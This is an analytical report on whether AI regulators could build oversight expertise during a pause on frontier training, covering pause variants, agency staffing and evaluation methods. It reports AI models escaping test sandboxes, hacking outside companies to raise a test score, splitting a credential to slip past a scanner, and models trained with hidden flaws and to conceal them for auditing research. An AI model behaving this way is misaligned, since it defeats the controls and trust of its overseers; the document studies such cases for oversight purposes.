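# Whether regulators can build AI expertise while frontier development is frozen

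## What regulators need to know about AI and what a freeze would stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given time. A proposed pause would halt the training of systems more capable than today's. One recurring argument from supporters is that a pause would give public bodies time to learn how to oversee the technology. Critics reply that officials learn oversight mostly by watching companies build and release new systems, so a freeze would leave them little to practise on.

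Suppose a public agency has two years in which no company trains a stronger model. The agency might be a regulator with power to set, check or enforce rules, or a public testing institute that advises one. Existing chatbots stay on sale, people go on using and misusing them, and the agency's staff can test them as much as they like. What the staff could have learned by the time training resumes, and which parts of the job they would still never have done, depend on the kind of knowledge and the kind of halt.

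### Four kinds of expertise

Knowing how models behave is the most familiar part of the job. It covers what a model can do, where its safeguards fail and how much its answers change with the wording of a request. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes four experts working for the UK's AI Security Institute who tried to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in various ways and used a custom algorithm when the chatbot declined. This kind of probing, called red-teaming, takes practice. So does elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to get the most out of a model. A tester who elicits badly may report that a dangerous model is harmless. Testers need a model to practise both skills on, but it doesn't have to be a new one.

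Testing a model reveals little about the company that made it, so officials also need to know how developers work: how engineers isolate a test environment, who reads the logs, who has the authority to stop a training run, and what the company does with a bad result when a launch date is near. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the breach forced the company to pause training. An inspector could test the model for months and still be unable to judge that response, because that requires knowing about the company's monitoring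 and chain of command. A developer can explain some of this in documents and interviews, but an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, would see more of it directly.

Someone then has to judge the evidence and reach a decision. Suppose a developer submits a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the argument rests on a low score in a test of help with biological weapons. Staff have to ask whether the test resembles the real danger, whether the testers pushed hard enough, and whether the model gamed the test. *Careers at CAISSI*, a recruitment page from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a team at the government's AI testing centre that assesses whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, whether its scores predict anything outside the test, and whether the statistics are sound. After the analysis, the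 regulator has to say yes, no or yes with conditions, often while doubts remain. Analysts can practise the analysis on an old model and safety case, and even check their answers against what happened later. The decision is harder to practise, because nobody loses money or runs a risk if a practice ruling is wrong.

Using legal powers is a separate skill. The EU's AI Act, for instance, lets officials demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models. An official who suspects that a company left a worrying result out of its file has to choose which document to ask for, word the request so that a vague reply will not satisfy it, and defend the request against the company's lawyers. A competition lawyer may be able to do this after a few months' briefing on AI, even though an excellent model tester may not know how. The lawyer probably would not need a new model to learn on.

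All of these skills include knowledge that people cannot fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, writing in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In a standard example, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories in the 1970s that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found no team that had succeeded from published papers alone; those that got the laser working had been in personal contact with people who already knew how. Similarly, an AI evaluation team can put its prompts, scripts and scoring rules into a manual, but not its sense that a model is about to stop refusing or that a transcript looks too clean. If much of oversight is like this, regulators would gain less from time to read during a freeze than from time to practise.

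But regulators do not need every skill they oversee. In a 2002 paper and then in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and his colleague Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. A person can acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with those people, without ever doing the work. Collins offered himself as evidence, because after years among gravitational-wave physicists he answered questions about their field so well that physicists could not reliably tell his answers from a specialist's.

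A public testing institute needs contributory expertise in testing models. Interactional expertise may be enough for training them, because an inspector who has never run a large training job can still notice when an engineer avoids a question. This ability comes from contact with working practitioners and presumably declines without it. A freeze would then do less harm to this ability if engineers stayed at the AI companies, working on safety or products, than if they left for other industries.

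### Four measures that go by the name of a pause

People use the word "pause" for measures that would leave a regulator in very different positions. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI risk, sorted the proposals into five groups:

- a simple pause of about six months;
- a "surgical" pause, which would fall just before dangerous AI arrives;
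- a "regulatory" pause, which would last until governments have set up an agency;
- a total stop;
- no pause at all.

David Manheim, who took part, was surprised by how misleading the terms were and thought many opponents had argued against something supporters were not suggesting. These groups differ mainly in timing and purpose, but what officials can learn depends more on which activity stops.

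A cap on training forbids only training runs above some level. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asked for one in 2023. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* make clear that the request did not cover all AI research and development, or the use of systems already on the market. The effect of a cap depends largely on what legislators choose to limit. A typical proposal in the 2023 debate was to limit training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. Such a limit could leave developers free to make post-training enhancements, which improve an existing model without a new large training run, and officials could observe those as they arrived. A limit on capability would forbid many of them. A short cap might also leave officials with almost as much live training to observe as they would have had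 without it. Astral Codex Ten reported that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

Under a hold on deployment, developers go on training stronger models but do not release them. How much a regulator loses depends on its access. An institute with the right to test unreleased models would keep much of live oversight, which means watching, testing and deciding on systems during development or soon after release. It would lose the chance to see how the public uses the new models. An agency that gets access to models only when customers do would see nothing new. Much can happen before a release, as in the OpenAI breach, when the agents broke out of a test.

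A stop to capability research would end work on methods for making models more capable, whatever the size of the training run. It is hard to define what the stop should cover, because safety and testing research can also teach people how to get more out of a model. For example, a strict rule could forbid elicitation, which a regulator's own testers do.

The widest measure also covers hardware. Astral Codex Ten's reason was that training methods grow more efficient and chips improve, so a limit on supercomputers alone restrains less each year, until someone could train a leading system on a laptop. A pause that leaves hardware alone also risks what the debaters called compute overhang, in which better chips accumulate while training is stopped and models then improve in one jump when it resumes. A hardware halt would give officials new work, tracking chips and inspecting data centres. This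 would teach them how to verify a halt but little about how models behave.

| Measure | What stops | What a regulator can still observe | What it can no longer observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | Training runs above a set level | Existing models in use, with their failures and misuse; new products and, under a compute limit, post-training enhancements; release decisions on models that developers had already trained | Training runs for stronger models, and the first tests and release decisions that follow them |
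| Hold on deployment | Release of new models | Training, internal use and pre-release tests of stronger models, if the regulator has access; older models in public use | How the public uses and misuses the new models |
| Stop to capability research | Work on more capable methods, large or small | Existing models in use; safety research on them; developers' records of past work | New methods in the making; most post-training enhancements; engineers at work on stronger systems |
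| Halt that also covers hardware | The work above, plus the making or installing of advanced chips | Chip stocks, data centres and compliance with the halt; existing models, while the machines that run them stay on | New methods and models, and the effect of more computing power on either |

A freeze, without further qualification, is the cap on training, with existing systems still in use.

### Who holds public expertise now

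Three public bodies hold much of the expertise that a freeze would affect. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and calls itself a research organisation. By its own account, it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. It tests leading models before and after release. It says that close collaboration with AI companies gives it privileged access to how they develop their systems, but it lists no power to compel them.

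Its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice. It first became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most of the literature uses. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* now uses that longer title, abbreviated to CAISSI. The second change presumably follows President Trump's executive order to rename AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reported the order's effects at NASA. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. NIST describes six small teams, none hiring as of September 2026, and gives no headcount. The director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

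Accounts of the American centre's funding differ, but all put it well below what the think tank IFP thinks its work requires. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the current level as $11.0 million and the request for the 2027 fiscal year as $28.0 million. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) put the last appropriation at $10 million in a letter asking for more. IFP counted an operating budget of $15 million, and estimated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the AI readiness tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan.

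The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to a law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

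The office's staff is small for that remit. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists more than 125 people in six units, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants as well as technologists. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, put the total at more than 140 in a parliamentary reply reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. She said over 40 worked in the AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. A Commission official quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* counted 145, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended 160 people for supervising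 general-purpose models by 2030. Even with the 38 more posts the Commission has proposed, the office's two most relevant teams would be well short of that number.

A freeze would affect these bodies unevenly. The British and American testers would have no stronger models to examine before release, which is a large part of the purpose of their agreements with developers. The AI Office could still request information about models already on the European market and order corrections to them. Its powers date only from August 2026, so it has yet to gain most of its experience in using them.

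### The promise of time for governance, 2023 to 2026

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, is the best-known early version of the promise. It had gathered 27,565 signatures by early May. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. In parallel, developers were to help policymakers speed up the building of governance, including "new and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to AI", tracking of powerful systems and a system of auditing and certification. The letter did not explain how the new authorities' staff would acquire their skill. Astral Codex Ten noted that in the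 debate later that year, the organisers could find nobody to argue for the plain six-month version. Manheim wanted a monitoring agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, and one form of his idea was a pause that lasts only until such an agency exists. Whether regulators can learn during a freeze matters a good deal in that version, because their readiness decides when the freeze ends. If they cannot, either the pause continues or it ends with an agency that is not ready to do its job.

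In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation able to slow frontier development so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace" (quoted in Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026) reported the next day. The signatories wrote that companies, governments and the public might at some point have to gain time to deal with new dangers, improve security and "strengthen oversight", and they asked the US government to support international work on the tools for doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The blogger thezvi, who reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories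 were asking for preparation, not for a slower pace now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as an extreme danger, objected that oversight might sound nice but asked how it would solve the problem. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, wanted to start with stronger domestic transparency about frontier training, internal deployment and safeguards, arguing that democratic decisions are impossible without that information. If that came first, officials would begin learning from live development before anyone slowed it, and they would already be partly trained when a later freeze began.

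## The case that regulators learn mainly from live development

Critics of a freeze expect officials to come out of it knowing little more than they did at the start. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Officials become good at oversight through practice with feedback. They make a judgement, find out whether it was right and adjust.
- New systems teach them most, because those systems fail in ways that nobody has seen before.
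- A freeze removes new systems.
- A freeze therefore stops most of the learning.

Critics of a freeze treat oversight as learning by doing, which yields information only when people develop or deploy a technology further. A supporter of a freeze can answer that some of it is learning by waiting, which yields information as time passes, even if the technology doesn't advance. The best-known statements of the critics' view are mostly about researchers, companies or society at large, so whether it also applies to regulators needs to be checked separately.

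### Belrose on feedback loops

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause in an essay for the same 2023 debate that Manheim took part in. She wrote about alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Hardly anyone gets a complex system right on the first try, she argued, so researchers need a tight feedback loop in which they evaluate what the system does, choose a correction and apply it. She thought a pause would break this loop by limiting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. In her view, people could already align GPT-4 "pretty well", so researchers would learn little from the few corrections left to make.

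Belrose argued from the history of alignment research. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and ran the occasional toy experiment. She called this period the last "pause" and thought it had gone badly. She wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which led the theoretical work, had since admitted failure, and that most people now considered a research programme that the computer scientist Stuart Russell began in 2016 irrelevant to modern systems. Once large models existed, companies showed that training on people's ratings of a model's answers could turn a hard-to-control model into a useful assistant. She expected a new pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

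This history shows that having a large model to study is better than having none, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a newer model is better to study than the one researchers already have. A freeze today would leave them with systems far stronger than GPT-4, some of which have broken out of test environments. Belrose's argument relied on GPT-4 being a nearly solved case, and anyone repeating it now would have to claim the same about today's frontier models.

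### OpenAI on iterative deployment

OpenAI's version of the argument is called iterative deployment: the company releases a series of gradually stronger systems and learns from the use of each. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* comes closest to applying this to officials. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI gives "people, policymakers, and institutions" time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and harms for themselves and put regulation in place. It also argued that planning "in a vacuum" was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far.

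OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, explains why lessons from current systems should help with future ones. The company used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly. On that view, people could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they warranted, as OpenAI says it did when it first held back GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of systems, in which developers make each one safe by learning from the one before.

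Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputed this account. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he said that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment and that many safety experts had welcomed its caution. If he is right, people can learn from a new system without immediately releasing it widely. Fortune (2025) reported a second complaint, that the statement tilts the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A regulator that learned mainly from releases would have a similar problem, because it would get much of its evidence after the decision that evidence was meant to inform.

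MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects to the implication that only companies like OpenAI can gather meaningful evidence about alignment. It adds that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that. The objection about evidence is a little unfair, since OpenAI's statement also describes testing models in secure settings with restricted capabilities. But MIRI's other point holds whatever officials might learn, because the harm from deployment can outweigh the value of the information it provides.

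OpenAI's call for an international body shows that it doesn't treat iterative deployment as a reason never to slow down. *Built for broad benefit*, which contains that call, also says that OpenAI expects to need AI systems working alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment. This is close to Belrose's view that safety work needs capable models.

OpenAI published its best evidence for iterative deployment on 20 July 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes an internal model trained to work on a single task for very long periods. In limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. One task came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to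 submit entries on GitHub, a public code site. The model was working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted to GitHub. In another task, a scanner stopped the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two fragments and reassembled them while the program was running.

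OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone. It then replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, and the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour. After that, OpenAI restored limited access.

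Nobody could have practised catching this behaviour on models that stopped when they hit a barrier, so the episode supports the claim that people learn most from new systems. But it also shows that a halt can help people learn. OpenAI found the failures in live use, then worked out how to detect and reduce them while it kept the model out of use. Its own staff learned this first hand. The post mentions no regulator among those watching, and an official who read it would have got only a short summary of what the engineers saw.

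### Two arguments from 2026

In a 2026 paper on the best time to build superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the push for one, could do harm. One is compute overhang, which could make capability jump when a pause ends. The world would then have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems and adapt to living with them.

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once developers have a system they could deploy, because people can then probe and stress-test it. The gains shrink as researchers solve the easier problems, so in one of his models the best policy is often a short pause at that point, lasting months or a small number of years. The model concerns the safety of superintelligence rather than the skill of officials, but what testers learn from one generation of AI systems plausibly also comes quickly at first and then slows.

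*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, argues that a large gap between what companies use internally and what the public can use makes it more likely that AI will outpace society's ability to understand it and react. Anthropic, for example, began using the first version of its Mythos model internally on 24 February and had still not released it to the public four months later. The post argues that giving access to a few chosen partners misses most of the benefit, because full public release better shows what a system can do and makes more people aware of it.

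Only part of this argument supports critics of a freeze. The author recommends against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down as well. Under a cap on training, companies could release what they had already built while no stronger model was in training, so the gap between their internal and public models would tend to narrow. The recommendation is also tentative, and the author admits that they could easily change their mind.

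### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that in a technology's early stages, when control is still possible, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies this dilemma to AI policy, noting that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

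The difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects supports the critics' case. A laboratory test can show that a model writes persuasive scam messages, but not how many people will use it to commit fraud or how banks will respond. Officials learn that once the model is in wide use, but by then firms and public services may depend on it, which makes it harder to control. Under a freeze, existing systems would continue to spread, and officials could study their effects without a stronger system becoming entrenched in the meantime. They would still have no direct evidence of what a stronger system would do.

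*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable; he wanted governance that adapts to new evidence. According to Genus and Stirling, his remedies included keeping options open, managing entrenchment and choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct. They also suggest that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may come from similar decisions, even before anyone has operational knowledge of the technology. For example, an official who knows how hospitals became dependent on a single software supplier can ask a useful question about AI contracts without having seen the next model.

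### From researchers to regulators

Belrose was writing about people who try to change how models behave. Regulators mostly test, judge and enforce, and her argument applies to some of that work much better than to the rest.

The argument applies best to knowledge of how models behave. Like a researcher, a tester at a public institute tries something, sees what the model does and tries again, but the tester's feedback is slower. A researcher can find out that a correction failed by running the model again, whereas a tester who has missed a dangerous ability may learn of it only when someone else elicits it, perhaps after months of public use. During a freeze, testers could still learn from such mistakes with existing models, but not from failures that appear only when a model becomes more capable or more persistent.

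To learn how developers work, an inspector needs access to the company more than a new model. Under a cap on training, engineers would still monitor agents, investigate incidents and decide whether to restore access to a system, as OpenAI's engineers did. But the inspector would not see the launch of a stronger model, when a rival may be close behind and staff may be tempted to read an ambiguous result favourably. Documents written afterwards might not record that pressure.

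The argument is weaker for judging evidence and making decisions, because live development gives poor feedback on them. If a regulator blocks a model, nobody finds out what its release would have done. If the regulator approves it and nothing goes wrong, the decision may have been sound or lucky, and even a long run of approvals without incident is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Officials would still get practice at deciding by a deadline and at writing conditions a company can meet. Whether that practice improves their decisions is an empirical question, and medical device reviewers are a closer comparison for answering it than alignment researchers.

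Officials can practise using their legal powers on systems already on the market, and Belrose's predictions suggest that a freeze would give them more practice. She expected companies to exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and governments to require approval for safety research that might also make models more capable. She counted both as drawbacks, but they would give officials real disputes to handle.

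### Objections to each step

Regulators can learn about a system by talking with its developer, as well as through practice with feedback. In April 2026 Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos but could not test the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that the talks had given the agency meaningful insight into how the model worked. Insight gained this way resembles the interactional expertise that Collins and Evans described. But an agency that can only talk to a company has to rely on the company's account, so conversation supplements testing more than replaces it.

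OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, which complicates the claim that regulators learn most from new systems. If each generation fails in new ways, some of what officials learn from overseeing today's launches will also become outdated. A critic can reasonably reply that officials should watch every generation so that they are never more than one behind. During a freeze, however, there are no new generations to miss. The problem would arise when the freeze ended, especially if capability then jumped.

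A reader of Bostrom's paper replied on an online forum that people are already learning to live with weaker AI, and that those systems will not go away during a pause. This is true of the models in use today, and it refutes the crude version of the argument, that a freeze would leave officials with nothing to watch. But Bostrom's sentence seems to be about the models that would have come between today's and those that follow the pause. Nobody can learn from those models if they are never built, and the reply does not address that loss.

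Some existing systems would also be new to officials when a freeze began. Acharya and Delaney write in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before releasing them publicly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) likewise predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. A regulator with the right to examine finished but unreleased models could therefore spend the early part of a freeze catching up with what developers already had.

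The conclusion assumes that officials would be watching live development if there were no freeze, but often they have been unable to. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, complained in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that companies develop models in secret and announce them only on release. It added that tests just before release do nothing to catch a system that misbehaves during training or internal use.

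Some officials can see little of frontier development, as the case of Anthropic's Mythos showed in 2026. According to The Decoder, Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only the German agency confirmed that it was even in talks with Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute, meanwhile, had tested the model and published an assessment. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access, although OpenAI had offered access to one of its models without being asked.

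Anthropic proposed access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. ENISA then spent most of the next few months negotiating while frontier development continued, and White House restrictions on foreign access complicated the talks further. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then a newer version, Mythos 5.1, existed, but ENISA would not receive it. A person familiar with the matter said that the British institute had not been given it either.

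Even good access may not show officials what they most need to judge. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that even with its new powers, the European AI Office cannot see the choices behind a company's safety claims, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The law does not require companies to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without telling companies how to make them. Without something like it, an official could follow an entire launch and see mainly its results.

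### Who would lose most from a freeze

The argument still applies to officials who already have access. During a freeze, a tester who sees unreleased models would lose the chance to observe new kinds of failure first-hand, and an evaluator inside a company would lose the chance to watch it make decisions about a stronger model under commercial pressure. Studying old systems and records can replace only part of that experience. An agency in ENISA's position would lose much less, and might even benefit, because it could finish testing one version before the next appeared.

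The effect on regulators' learning also depends on how long the freeze lasts. If testers learn most soon after a new generation of models arrives, a halt of a few months at that point would do little harm and might give them time they would otherwise lack. After several years, they would probably be finding fewer surprises in the same models and losing contact with engineers who had moved on to other work. Regulators do not learn automatically from live development, so critics who rely on this argument have as much reason to demand access for regulators now as to oppose a freeze later.

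## The case that existing models are enough to learn from

A supporter of a freeze can reply that officials have hardly begun to learn from the models they already have. Companies replace a model before outsiders have studied it properly, and few outsiders get to examine it closely. On this view, a freeze would give regulators the study time they need, but their access to the models would still depend on laws and agreements.

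### Karnofsky's claim, then and now

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave an early version of this view in *We're Not Ready* (2023), writing that "we can already learn a huge amount" by studying the best AI systems of the time. He also thought a modest increase in scale, or a better way of using an existing model, might produce something capable of catastrophe. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted a worldwide pause on more capable general systems, the methods behind them and the hardware.

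He was less sure about narrower measures. He thought a US limit on large training runs would probably be good even if it didn't restrict improvements to existing models, but he had very low confidence in that. In practice, he supported policies under which companies commit in advance to conditions for pausing. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

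Later work supports his claim that there was a lot left to learn. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites a measurement in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 percent of a set of programming problems with light elicitation and 62.2 percent with heavy elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that elicitation made much more difference than a change of model version on certain agent tasks. Even specialists have been short of time for this work. Starace notes that METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the software around two of the models in a major study, and did less for the rest.

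A freeze in 2023 would have left officials with GPT-4 to study. They could have become very good at testing chatbots, but not at overseeing today's long-running agents. Karnofsky's claim is stronger now because officials could study those agents during a freeze.

### Getting more out of a fixed model

Capability keeps improving under a cap on training because developers and users keep finding post-training enhancements. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the common ones. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model for a particular purpose. Prompting methods change the instructions given to the model, such as by adding worked examples. Scaffolding, or a harness, is software around the model that helps it break a task into steps and use tools.

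Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much extra training compute would have improved a model as much as each such technique did. For most of the techniques they surveyed, it was more than five times the original compute, and for some it was more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. They ran no experiments, however, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that nearly all the enhancements they studied date from 2022 and 2023. It would be unwise to assume that a frozen model would keep improving at that rate for years.

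Starace, an independent researcher, measured how much the scaffold alone matters. Starace gave five models the same 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model worked inside three scaffolds. In one it alternated between thinking and acting, in another it took the roles of planner, actor and reviewer, and in the last it wrote a full plan before using any tool. Starace planned three attempts per question, or 6,255 runs in total, of which 5,907 finished.

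Changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by 28 percentage points when Starace excluded runs hit by a software fault, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. Opus, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, gained the most on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The simplest scaffold had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the gap. The study ran on Inspect, free testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, so a public agency could do the same work.

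Developers have found similar gaps in their own models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent, at lower cost, with one that has these features. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none.

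A testing team can practise on gaps like these. It takes a released model and a fixed set of tasks, records the model's score in a plain scaffold, and predicts how much a better scaffold will raise it. Then it reads the transcripts to find where the model fails, changes the scaffold or the prompts, and runs the tasks again. Other teams do the same separately, and each team compares its result with the best score to see how much it missed. Nobody knows the model's true maximum, so even the team with the best score may have missed a lot.

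The team would also learn to distrust its own software. *Position* (2026) describes a 3,700-line harness for comparing AI agents on research tasks. Its builders revised the format of its results 13 times in five weeks, usually because their analysis needed something they had not recorded. At one point, a mismatch between two parts of the program made it record every script failure as a success. An official who has made a mistake like that is more likely to look for similar ones in a company's report.

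Researchers disagree about how long this skill will matter. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that companies now train models to do much of what scaffolds used to do, so a strong model needs only a basic scaffold. That fits poorly with Starace's result for Opus, though the two studies used different kinds of tasks. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that, on one platform, scaffolds that models built for themselves raised the score by 0.17, while scaffolds that stronger models built for them raised it by 0.31. During a freeze, the most capable model would have no stronger model to build scaffolds for it, so testers might see only the smaller kind of gain.

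*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates methods that make a model's existing behaviour more reliable from those that give it new abilities. If many enhancements add new abilities, officials would have something close to a new system to assess every few months, even under a cap on training. This would help them build expertise, but it would worry anyone who expected the freeze to stop capabilities from advancing.

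### Red-teaming for rare failures

Knowing when to stop may be the part of red-teaming that takes longest to learn. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), researchers gave an AI agent office tasks, such as correcting a contract price, and repeated each 8, 16 or 32 times. On one task the agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs, although all 32 counted as passes.

At that rate, a tester who tried the task once would see no damage seven times out of eight. Eight clean runs in a row would happen about a third of the time, and the tester would need 23 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the damage at least once. With 4 failures in 32 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 29 percent, and at the low end the tester would need 85 runs for the same chance. Testers can do this kind of work without a new model, but it takes patience and computing time.

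The format of a test can matter as much as the number of runs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model scored 90 percent on a test of bias when the questions came with answer options, and 99 percent on the same questions without them. The change in format raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others, and the choice of scoring rule could create or reverse a finding. A regulator with a pass mark of 95 percent would have failed the model on the version with answer options and approved it on the version without them.

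During a freeze, companies would presumably keep fixing the safeguards on the models they sell. Red-teamers could then report a weakness, wait for the fix and attack again. They would learn which fixes last. They rarely have time to find this out when a new model arrives every few months.

### Models with planted flaws

Auditors who find nothing wrong with an ordinary model cannot tell whether they missed something. Researchers get around this by training a hidden flaw into a model and asking other people to find it. Afterwards everyone can compare the auditors' findings with the actual flaw.

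*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models for this purpose. The researchers started with Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, and trained it to show 14 troubling behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to a country. They made four versions for each behaviour. Two learned it from sample conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, one version was then trained not to confess by a weaker method and the other by a stronger one.

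An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited the models. It questioned each one at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone. This rose to 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, which used a helper model to write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse than this. A human team might do better or worse than the agent, but it could use the same models, because the researchers released all of them.

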